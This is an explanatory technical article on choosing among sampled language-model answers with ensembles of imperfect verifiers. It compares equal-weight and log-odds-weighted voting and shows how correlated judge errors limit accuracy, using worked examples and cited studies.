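# Weighted and unweighted verifier ensembles for choosing among model answers

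## Choosing one answer from many with imperfect verifiers

A language model samples each token from a probability distribution, so asking it the same question a hundred times often produces conflicting final answers. Repeated sampling, which means collecting many responses to the same question, raises the chance that at least one is correct, but a person or program must then find a correct one without an answer key.

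In a few fields, software can check a model's answers. A proof checker can check whether a formal proof holds, and a test suite can check, though less reliably, whether a program works. In other fields, developers use a *verifier*, which here means a second model that scores a candidate answer to a question. These verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and a natural remedy is to run several and combine their scores. The simplest method gives every verifier the same weight. It sometimes picks worse answers than one of those verifiers would have picked alone, so researchers look for better weights.

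### Best-of-N selection and its ceiling

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) compiled GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained verifiers to judge whether a model's solution was correct. For each test problem, they sampled many candidate solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This method is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of candidates sampled.

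Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sampled answer. A random pick from the pool would score the same on average, so any verifier worth running has to beat it. Pass@K is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among K candidates; many papers use the word "coverage" for it. To estimate it from N samples of which C are correct, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, average this quantity over the questions:

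$$1-\binom{N-C}{K}\Big/\binom{N}{K}$$

The fraction is the chance that K draws without replacement are all wrong. If four of eight samples are right, the estimate is 1/2 for one draw and 1 − 6/28, or about 0.79, for two draws.

Selection accuracy is the share of questions on which the returned answer is correct. It cannot exceed Pass@K because, as *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) explains, every selector fails on a question whose pool holds no correct answer. This bound does not assume independence. A better verifier can bring selection accuracy closer to Pass@K, but raising Pass@K itself requires better or more candidates. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) call the difference between Pass@K and selection accuracy the generation-verification gap.

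The gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers can be very large. Brown and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest improvement they saw from any selection method without an answer key was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

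Multiple-choice benchmarks exaggerate the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. In *Weaver*, a web account of the same group's work, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report that Llama 3.1 8B has a Pass@100 of 95.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while choosing its most frequent answer scores 30.7%. A model guessing blindly among four options would almost surely pick the right letter at least once in 100 tries. Some of the candidates counted as correct must therefore have reached the right letter by luck, despite faulty reasoning, and a verifier that reads the reasoning has little reason to prefer them.

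### What verifiers return, and how they err

A reward model is a network trained to give an answer a numerical quality score, typically using data on which of two answers people preferred. The score has no natural unit and often no bounds. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, point out that reward models trained on different data use different scales, so adding their scores makes no obvious sense.

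An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to judge whether an answer is correct, or how good it is. Developers may ask it for a yes or no, a rating on a short scale, or a probability. To get a probability, they give the model the question, the solution and an instruction to judge it, then read the log probability of the token "Yes" or "No", as *GenSelect* (2025) describes.

A threshold turns any score into a verdict, and then two rates describe the verifier. Its true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts. Its false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. (The true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate, and balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates.) Here are invented verdicts from three verifiers on eight candidates for one question:

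| Candidate | Correct? | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| 2 | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| 3 | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| 4 | yes | accept | reject | reject |
| 5 | no | accept | accept | accept |
| 6 | no | accept | reject | accept |
| 7 | no | reject | accept | reject |
| 8 | no | reject | reject | reject |
| True positive rate | | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
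| False positive rate | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B and C have the same error rates, but their errors overlap differently with A's. Among the wrong answers, A accepts candidates 5 and 6. B accepts one of those two and one of the two that A rejects, so knowing whether A accepts a wrong answer doesn't help predict whether B will. C accepts the same two wrong answers as A.

A and B are *conditionally independent*: for anyone who already knows whether an answer is correct, one verifier's verdict carries no further information about the other's. With $S_A$ and $S_B$ for the verdicts and $Y$ for correctness,

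$$P(S_A, S_B \mid Y) = P(S_A \mid Y)\,P(S_B \mid Y).$$

The condition on $Y$ matters because any two useful verifiers agree more often than chance, since both tend to accept right answers. Only agreement beyond that counts as dependence. When this extra agreement consists of mistakes on the same answers, the verifiers have shared errors.

Real judges look more like A and C. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight LLM judges on answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. On average, the judges accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. If their errors were independent, six or more judges would accept a given wrong answer about 15% of the time. They actually did so for a third of the 11,015 wrong answers.

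### What verifier errors cost

False acceptances set a limit that more sampling cannot lift. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made the point about systems that keep sampling until something passes an imperfect check such as a unit test: more attempts do nothing to lower the chance that the check passes a wrong answer. Iyengar turns it into an exact formula. Suppose each sample is correct with probability $p$, the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, and the system returns a random candidate from those accepted. With N independent samples it returns a correct answer with probability

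$$S_N=\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),\qquad s=\tau p+f(1-p).$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the verifier accepts any one sample. The bracket is the chance that it accepts at least one of the $N$ samples, and the fraction is the share of accepted answers that are right. As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the fraction stays the same, so the chance of choosing a right answer approaches the fraction. On average, the judges accept 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. For a question that the model gets right one time in five, these rates give a limit of 31%, and four samples already reach 30%.

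With graded scores, the system returns the highest-scoring candidate rather than any accepted one. With many samples, its accuracy therefore depends on the share of right answers at the very top of the score range. Iyengar notes that this share can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers, depending on the verifier.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured the damage from verifier errors in a controlled test. A one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. The verifier was a program that compared each final answer with the key, and Hou flipped its verdicts at a chosen rate. Another version of the verifier checked only the answer's format.

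| Selector, 32 candidates per question | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 0.772 |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 |
| Most frequent answer, no verifier | 0.455 |
| Verifier with 30% of verdicts flipped | 0.287 |
| Format check only | 0.213 |
| Verifier with 50% of verdicts flipped | 0.211 |
| No selection (base rate) | 0.209 |

A perfect verifier matches Pass@32. A verifier that is 90% accurate achieves 57% of the possible gain over the base rate. One that is 70% accurate achieves 14%, which is much worse than choosing the most common answer without a verifier.

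The number of wrong answers the verifier accepts seems enough to explain the steep drop. When only one of the 32 answers is right, a verifier with a 10% flip rate accepts about three of the 31 wrong ones and may reject the right one. If ties are broken at random, the right answer is chosen about 27% of the time, whereas a perfect verifier would always find it. Hou attributes the fragility to nearly equal scores among the top candidates, but that explanation fits graded scores better than these yes/no verdicts.

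These exact figures are specific to Hou's setup, where the flips don't depend on the content of the answers. A learned verifier errs on particular kinds of answer, and Hou says the results may not carry over to learned reward models with correlated errors.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) evaluates a learned judge on 5,000 prompts with four candidate responses each. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but selecting by those scores captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Best-of-N selection can use only differences between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was 0.27. The scores were also coarse, and 67% of pairwise comparisons ended in a tie.

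### Voting over answers and voting among verifiers

In the literature, "majority vote" refers to two unrelated procedures. *Majority voting over answers*, also called self-consistency, returns the most frequent final answer among the candidates and uses no verifier. *Voting among verifiers* returns the candidate that the most verifiers accept.

Suppose 60 of 100 samples end in 12, which is wrong, and 40 end in 15, which is right. A majority vote over the answers returns 12. A panel of verifiers may still return one of the 15s, because its scores don't depend on how common an answer is. The majority vote also requires final answers that a program can match, such as numbers or letters, so it can't be applied directly to essays or proofs.

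Lifshitz and colleagues compared choosing answers by approvals from a panel of LLM judges with choosing them by a vote over the answers, using 16 candidates per question. On MATH, with answers from Gemini-1.5-Flash, the panel reached 66.0% accuracy and the vote 59.0%. With answers from GPT-4o, the vote did slightly better, at 77.3% against 76.3%, but that is a difference of only three questions on a test set of 300.

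### Equal weights, unequal weights, and what to compare them with

Write $s_{jk}$ for the score that verifier $k$ gives candidate $j$, on some common scale, with $m$ verifiers in all. A naive ensemble returns the candidate with the highest value of

$$f_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}s_{jk}.$$

If the scores are yes/no verdicts coded as 1 and 0, this is the vote among verifiers. A weighted ensemble replaces the equal shares with weights that reflect how informative each verifier is:

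$$f_j=\sum_{k=1}^{m}w_k\,s_{jk}.$$

Giving a verifier a weight of zero drops it, so using the best verifier alone is an extreme case of a weighted ensemble. Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, made the comparison between weighted and unweighted ensembles prominent.

In the example with eight invented candidates, verifier A alone accepts six, four of them right, so a random choice among those six succeeds with probability 2/3. Adding B at equal weight leaves four candidates tied with two approvals each, three of them right, which raises the probability to 3/4. C has the same error rates as B, but adding it instead leaves five candidates tied, three of them right, which lowers the probability from 2/3 to 3/5.

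A claim that an ensemble lowered accuracy needs a baseline, because doing worse than the best single verifier, a smaller ensemble, or a randomly picked candidate are very different failures. Saad-Falcon and colleagues averaged the ten reward models ranked highest on the public RewardBench leaderboard and used the average to choose among 100 candidates. Across four benchmarks, the ensemble's average selection accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 72.7% for the leaderboard's top model alone and 68.4% for taking the first sample. The ensemble therefore lowered accuracy relative to one of its members but raised it slightly relative to no selection.

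*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a naive ensemble of seven verifiers did worse than a random pick on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The ensemble scored 51.4%, the random pick 52.1%, and the best verifier 53.5%. On problems from the shortlist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a naive ensemble of nine verifiers scored 63.8%, against 59.7% for the best of them. The ensemble trailed the random pick by only four or five questions out of 649, and its Olympiad lead was only five out of 123. In both cases, the best verifier was identified in hindsight from the answer key, which nobody has when choosing a verifier for new questions.

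The comparison with a smaller ensemble also relied on true labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the labels to pick the strongest of their 33 verifiers, and averaging only those raised selection accuracy by an average of 3.6 points over the full naive ensemble.

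## Why an equal-weight average can do worse than its best member

An equal-weight panel can do worse than its best verifier because the verifiers share errors, but this can also happen when they err independently, since the weak verifiers count as much as the strong one. Real verifiers differ a lot in quality. Among those that Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined, selection accuracy varied by up to 37.5%.

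### Three independent votes

Take three verifiers that each accept or reject an answer. Their verdicts are correct with probability 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, whether the answer is right or wrong, and they err independently. The majority verdict is correct when all three are correct (probability 0.378) or when exactly two are:

$$0.378+0.252+0.162+0.042=0.834$$

The first verifier alone has an accuracy of 0.9. The majority overrules it only when the two weaker verifiers both disagree with it. They are both wrong when it is right in 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 10.8% of cases, and both right when it is wrong in 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 4.2% of cases. Majority voting therefore lowers accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, from 0.9 to 0.834.

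Two verifiers should be able to overrule a more accurate third only if the product of their odds of being correct exceeds the third's odds. *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules* (Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir, 2008) gives a more general theorem on when two more voters improve a majority, and this is the case where the majority starts as a single voter. A verifier with accuracy $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$, so the accuracies here of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 give odds of 9, 2.33 and 1.5. The product of the two lower odds is 3.5, which is less than 9, so adding those two verifiers does not help. Two equally accurate helpers would each need odds above 3, or an accuracy above 0.75, before a three-way vote could beat the 0.9 verifier.

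### Log-odds weights

Taking logarithms turns the product of odds into a sum, so each verifier can carry a fixed weight:

$$w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The three weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. The two weak votes add up to 1.25 and can't outweigh the strong one, so the weighted vote always follows the strong verifier, and the ensemble's accuracy returns to 0.9.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, independently arrived at the general theorem: under certain assumptions, no decision rule of any kind is more accurate than a majority vote with these weights. (Shapley and Grofman learned afterwards that researchers in pattern recognition already had the same mathematics.) The argument is short. For a given pattern of verdicts,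 let $A$ be the verifiers that accept the answer and $R$ those that reject it. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{verdicts}\mid\text{right answer})}{P(\text{verdicts}\mid\text{wrong answer})}=\prod_{i\in A}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\Big/\prod_{i\in R}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

If the answer was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, it is probably right when this ratio exceeds 1, which happens exactly when the weights in $A$ sum to more than the weights in $R$. No rule is more accurate than one that picks the likelier option for every possible pattern.

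An ensemble with the best weights often does better than any single member. Shapley and Grofman consider five voters with accuracies 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A single 0.9 voter is correct with probability 0.900, a simple majority with 0.877, and the weighted vote with 0.927. The weighted vote follows the two strong voters when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they disagree.

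A voter's weight depends only on that voter's own accuracy, but its effect on the result also depends on the other voters. With accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, for example, the best rule is to follow the third voter alone. If the first voter's accuracy rises to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority of all three.

Berend and colleagues list the theorem's assumptions. One of two options is correct, and each is equally likely beforehand to be the correct one. The two kinds of mistake are equally bad. The voters decide independently, and each voter's accuracy is the same whichever option is correct. Whoever sets the weights knows these accuracies.

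Best-of-N selection relaxes one of these assumptions. It ranks candidates for the same question, so the prior chance that a candidate is right adds the same constant to every score and does not affect the ranking.

Ranking also gives weak verifiers something useful to do. Suppose the three verifiers with accuracies 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 must choose between one right and one wrong candidate, with a coin toss for any tie that remains:

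| Task | Best verifier alone | Equal votes | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject one answer | 0.900 | 0.834 | 0.900 |
| Choose between one right and one wrong answer | 0.900 | 0.887 | 0.944 |

The strong verifier gives both candidates the same verdict 18% of the time. The weak verifiers can break these ties, and with log-odds weights they never outweigh the strong verifier when its two verdicts differ.

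The assumption of equal accuracy on right and wrong answers fails badly for LLM judges, which tend to accept too much. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give the weight for unequal error rates. With verdicts coded as 1 and 0, a true positive rate $\tau$ and a false positive rate $f$, it is

$$w=\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}-\ln\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

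The average judge in Iyengar's data accepts 93% of right answers but rejects only 51% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is 71%, and it gets a weight of 2.55. A verifier that is 71% accurate on both kinds of answer would get only 1.79. The lenient judge gets more weight because its rejections are strong evidence, since it rejects wrong answers seven times as often as right ones. Weights based on balanced accuracy alone would be the same for both verifiers.

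### What happens to Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for giving every voter one vote is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If voters are independent and share the same accuracy, above one half, the accuracy of their majority vote rises toward 1 as the group grows. When each voter has an accuracy of 0.6, the majority vote has an accuracy of 0.648 with three voters and 0.710 with seven.

When verifiers differ in accuracy, an equal-weight majority vote can do worse than its best member. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, report that a majority of voters with unequal skill still approaches certainty as the group grows without limit, as long as their average accuracy stays above one half. This does not guarantee that a finite panel will match its best member. Adding two verifiers of accuracy 0.6 to one of accuracy 0.9 lowers the majority's accuracy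 to 0.792. Adding more eventually helps, but it takes more than thirty of the weak verifiers to get back to 0.9, and only if all of them err independently.

Berend and colleagues proved that simple majorities of the best voter, the best three, the best five and so on can rank in any order of accuracy, depending on the voters' skills. A developer who adds verifiers in order of quality and stops at the first drop in accuracy may therefore stop too early.

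### Averaged scores

Averaging graded scores has the same problem, except that the weak verifiers dilute the strong one instead of outvoting it. Suppose the verifiers are conditionally independent, and each one's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among right answers and also among wrong ones. Without a common scale, an equal-weight average would in effect give more weight to verifiers whose scores vary more. Let verifier $k$'s separation, $d_k$, be its mean score for right answers minus its mean score for wrong ones.

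In an equal average of $m$ verifiers, the gap between right and wrong answers is the mean of the $d_k$. Independent noise partly cancels, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to $1/\sqrt m$. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the separation of the average:

$$D_{\text{equal}}=\frac{\frac1m\sum_k d_k}{1/\sqrt m}=\frac{\sum_k d_k}{\sqrt m}.$$

A new verifier always increases the denominator. If its own $d_k$ is small, the numerator barely grows and the separation falls.

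With weights $w_k$, the separation is $\sum_k w_kd_k\big/\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is largest when each weight is proportional to the verifier's own separation, and then

$$D_{\text{best}}=\sqrt{\sum_k d_k^2}.$$

With one right and one wrong candidate, the difference between their scores has mean $D$, the separation, and standard deviation $\sqrt2$. The method therefore selects the right one with probability $\Phi(D/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy is different for a larger pool, but under these assumptions the method with the greater separation is still more accurate.

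Here is a strong verifier with $d=1.5$, joined by up to three weak ones with $d=0.2$:

| Panel | Separation, equal weights | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong verifier alone | 1.50 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Plus one weak verifier | 1.20 | 0.802 | 0.858 |
| Plus two | 1.10 | 0.781 | 0.860 |
| Plus three | 1.05 | 0.771 | 0.862 |

Most of the difference between the last two columns comes from the loss caused by equal weighting. The three weak verifiers provide so little information that adding them gains only 0.6 points even with perfect weighting, while adding them with equal weights loses 8.5 points.

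The equal average has the advantage that nobody needs to know which verifier is the strong one. Picking one of the four at random would give an average accuracy of 0.631, well below 0.771. Under these assumptions, with every $d_k$ positive, an equal average always beats a randomly chosen member. A single member beats it only if that member's separation is more than $\sqrt m$ times the panel's mean, and finding such a member requires labels or some substitute for them.

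### When a new verifier improves an equal average

Let $m$ verifiers have a mean separation $\bar d$, so that their equal average has separation $\sqrt m\,\bar d$. A newcomer with separation $d$ improves the average if

$$\frac{m\bar d+d}{\sqrt{m+1}}>\sqrt m\,\bar d,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d>\bar d\left(\sqrt{m(m+1)}-m\right).$$

The factor in brackets is 0.41 for one existing member, 0.45 for two and 0.46 for three, and it approaches 0.5 as the panel grows. To help, a new verifier therefore has to be at least roughly half as good as the average existing member. In the table above, the first weak verifier had a separation of 0.2 but would have needed 0.62 to help.

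The bar depends on the members' mean, so each weak addition lowers it for the next one. If someone kept adding verifiers with $d=0.2$, the separation would stop falling after five or six and then slowly rise. It would exceed the strong verifier's 1.5 when the forty-second weak verifier was added.

Psychologists found the same threshold in pairs of people. In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami and colleagues gave pairs of observers a visual discrimination task and let them discuss it. Pairs with nearly equal sensitivity did better than either member, while pairs with very different sensitivities did worse than their better member. Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel repeated the test without speech in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (2021). Two people each judged which of two brief displays contained a patch of higher contrast.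 When they disagreed, they chose a joint answer by moving a pair of linked handles that let each feel the other's force.

In the model used in both studies, each person contributes a signal measured in units of their own noise, and the pair adds the two signals with equal weight. The pair's sensitivity is then $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$, which is the formula above for two verifiers. It exceeds the better member's sensitivity only if the weaker member has more than $\sqrt2-1$, or about 41%, of that sensitivity. Pezzulo and colleagues found that, as predicted, pairs above this threshold outperformed their better member and pairs below it did worse. Only a handful of pairs fell below the threshold, so the evidence that such pairs do worse is thin. Migdał, Rączaszek-Leonardi and colleagues (2011) extended the pair models to groups of any size.

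### When equal weights are best

For graded scores, equal weights are optimal if all verifiers have the same separation and every pair has the same correlation. This follows from a formula for combining the scores of several models, which *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) takes from classical detection theory. The best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}d$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the scores once correctness is known and $d$ is the list of separations. A uniform correlation reduces what the panel can achieve but gives no reason to weight one verifier more than another.

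Equal weights are optimal when verifiers have equal quality and symmetric dependence, but they can also be optimal in other cases. Suppose two verifiers have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with a third. Equal weights are optimal if the correlated pair have separations of 0.9 each and the third has 0.6. The correlated verifiers are individually better, but they partly repeat each other, and the two effects cancel. Few real panels will be balanced this way by accident.

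If the verifiers are independent but unequal, the cost of equal weights depends on how uneven they are. Let $c$ be the standard deviation of the $d_k$ divided by their mean. Then

$$\frac{D_{\text{equal}}}{D_{\text{best}}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}.$$

Equal weights lose only 3% of the separation when $c$ is 0.25, and 11% when it is 0.5. In the panel of one strong and three weak verifiers, $c$ is 1.07 and the loss is 32%. A developer whose verifiers are all of similar quality has little to gain from weighting, and might well get worse results if the weights are poor.

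With yes/no votes, equal weights can be optimal even when the voters differ in accuracy. For an odd number of independent voters, a simple majority is optimal as long as every possible majority has more total weight than the minority opposing it. It is enough to check the smallest possible majority made up of the weakest voters. Voters with accuracies of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.70 meet this condition, since the two weakest have a combined log-odds weight of 1.02 and the strongest has 0.85. With graded scores, however, any difference in separation between independent verifiers shifts the best weights at least a little.

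Shapley and Grofman also suggested that a simple majority may be nearly optimal in large groups. This is plausible for accuracy, since with enough independent voters both weighted and unweighted votes are almost certain to be right. But the ratio above does not depend on panel size. If the question is hard and the panel's separation is still modest, equal weighting causes the same proportional loss in an uneven panel of thirty verifiers as in one of three.

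### Verifiers worse than chance

A verifier that is correct 50% of the time has log-odds of zero, and the best rule ignores it. Below 50%, the log-odds are negative. If the panel counts a verifier's acceptance as evidence against an answer, a verifier that is correct 30% of the time is as informative as one that is correct 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues allow negative weights in their ensembles for this reason, so a reward model that tends to prefer worse answers can still contribute.

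An equal average can't give a negative weight to a verifier that tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones. If one verifier has $d=1.5$ and another has $d=-0.5$, their equal average has a separation of 0.71 and chooses correctly between one right and one wrong candidate with probability 0.691. The strong verifier alone chooses correctly with probability 0.856, and the best weights, in the ratio 3 to −1, raise this to 0.868.

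A verifier that is worse than chance can also make a larger majority less reliable. Grofman and colleagues show that if voters are independent and each is better than chance, a larger majority is more likely to be correct. Their counterexample has two voters with accuracy 0.8 and a third who is always wrong. A two-to-one majority is then correct two times in three, but a unanimous vote is always wrong because it includes the third voter.

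### Known weights and estimated weights

If the true accuracies are known, adding a verifier can never make the optimal weighted ensemble worse, because giving the new verifier a weight of zero reproduces the old ensemble. The same result follows from the formula for scores, where each new $d_k^2$ adds to the sum under the root. With accept-or-reject votes, the gain may be exactly zero, as it was for the verifiers with accuracies 0.7 and 0.6.

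The guarantee no longer holds when the weights have to be estimated. Suppose a developer tests the three verifiers on 20 labelled answers. On average they would judge 18, 14 and 12 of them correctly, but by chance they get 16, 15 and 13. The estimated accuracies are then 0.80, 0.75 and 0.65, which give weights of 1.39, 1.10 and 0.62. The two weaker verifiers have a combined weight of 1.72, so together they can overrule the strongest. Chance errors of one or two answers per verifier have therefore turned the weighted vote on a single answer into a simple majority, with an accuracy of 0.834 and no benefit from weighting.

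Smaller errors in the estimated weights may not change the outcome of a vote, because many sets of weights produce the same decisions. Berend and colleagues count only seven distinct weighted majority rules for five voters ranked by skill. For three voters, the only two rules are to follow the best voter or take a simple majority. The estimates only need to be accurate enough to select the right rule.

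For scores, the break-even point is easy to work out. Let a strong verifier have separation $D$, add an independent weak one with separation $d$, and let $s$ be the standard error of the estimate of $d$. If the error in the strong verifier's own weight is negligible and $d$ and $s$ are small compared with $D$, the expected change in the ensemble's separation is approximately

$$\frac{d^2-s^2}{2D}.$$

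Adding a verifier helps on average only if its separation, $d$, is larger than the error in estimating it, $s$. With $n$ labelled right answers and $n$ labelled wrong ones, all independent, $s$ is $\sqrt{2/n}$. A verifier with $d=0.2$ therefore needs more than about 50 of each to help, and more still if many of the answers are candidates for the same few questions. Each further weak verifier adds its own estimation error, so a large panel with few labels can lose considerable accuracy. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted their ensemble weights to 1% of the labelled data instead of all of it, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

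## Choosing verifiers whose errors differ

Even perfectly estimated weights can't correct a mistake that every verifier makes. If all the verifiers score the same wrong answer above the right one, any average of their scores with positive weights will too. How often the verifiers make the same mistakes therefore limits how much weighting can help, and that frequency depends largely on which verifiers developers choose.

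### The effective number of votes

Let $m$ verifiers have the same separation $d$, with scores that again have a standard deviation of 1 among right answers and among wrong ones. This time, every pair of verifiers has correlation $r$ once correctness is known. The average score then has variance

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\bigl(m+m(m-1)r\bigr)=\frac{1+(m-1)r}{m}.$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the verifiers' own variances and the second from their covariances. An average of $n$ independent verifiers would have variance $1/n$, so the panel is as informative as

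$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent verifiers. This is the *effective number of votes*. For any positive correlation, it approaches $1/r$ as the panel grows and never exceeds it.

| Correlation $r$ | 3 verifiers | 9 verifiers | 33 verifiers | Ceiling, $1/r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, 33 verifiers count as 3.1 independent ones. Doubling the panel to 66 would raise this only to 3.2, while halving the correlation would raise it to 5.7.

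The panel's separation is $d\sqrt{m_{\text{eff}}}$. If $d=1$, a single verifier chooses correctly between one right and one wrong candidate with probability 0.760, and 33 independent verifiers would almost never choose wrongly. If the verifiers have a correlation of 0.3, 33 of them choose correctly with probability 0.894, and adding more could raise this to only 0.902. Wang and colleagues derive the same factor and the same levelling-off for a pool of equally reliable models.

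Equal weights are optimal for such a uniform panel, so the ceiling holds for every choice of weights. When some pairs are more correlated than others, the formula with the mean correlation still describes the equal average, but other weights may do better. Suppose eight of nine equally accurate verifiers have correlations of 0.9 with one another, and the ninth is independent. The mean correlation is 0.7, and the equal average counts as 1.4 votes. The best weights give the ninth verifier almost half the total and raise the count to 2.1 votes. Weights based on accuracy alone would be equal, because all nine verifiers are equally accurate.

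A developer choosing a new verifier has to consider both its quality and its overlap with the panel. Let the existing verifier have separation $D$, and the newcomer have separation $d$ and correlation $r$ with it. With the best weights, the squared separation rises by

$$\frac{(d-rD)^2}{1-r^2}.$$

A newcomer that merely copied the existing verifier's score and added noise would have separation $rD$, so it would contribute nothing. Here are two possible additions to a verifier with $D=1.5$:

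| Added verifier | Its separation | Its correlation with the first | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Accurate but similar | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.850 | 0.858 |
| Weaker but different | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.864 | 0.876 |

The weaker verifier is the better one to add with either set of weights. Adding the more accurate one lowers the accuracy of an equally weighted average, even though it is 80% as good as the existing verifier.

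### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula, from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*, to nine LLM judges from seven model families. The judges were two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), two Meta models (Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

Three of the four datasets test natural language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses between two hypotheses. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of these three datasets, all labeled by 100 people, and treated the most common human label as correct. The fourth dataset has 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses.

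Kohli recorded which of the nine judges were wrong on each item, then computed the correlation between the errors of each of the 36 pairs. On MNLI, the correlation averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). Panels of five drawn from the nine averaged 1.96, and by the formula for effective votes, an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only 2.6.

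All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

Some of the correlation could come from hard items, which every judge would tend to miss. To check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The mean correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the correlation. This test would not detect items that are hard for language models but on which people agree.

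Wrong reference labels could also make the judges' errors correlate, since all the judges that answered correctly are marked wrong together. But they are unlikely to explain most of the correlation. The panel still counted as only 2.67 votes on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and as 1.99 on RewardBench, where the labels don't depend on a vote among annotators.

Kohli then tried three ways of weighting the votes unequally. The first weighted each judge by its accuracy. The second was Dawid-Skene, the 1979 method that estimates error rates from the ratings alone. The third took weights from the inverse of the error-correlation matrix, so that judges with overlapping errors counted for less. The first and third used true labels, and cross-validation kept the test items out of the fitting. For comparison, Kohli simulated judges that had the same error patterns but voted independently.

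| Accuracy, % | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Correlation-based weights | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

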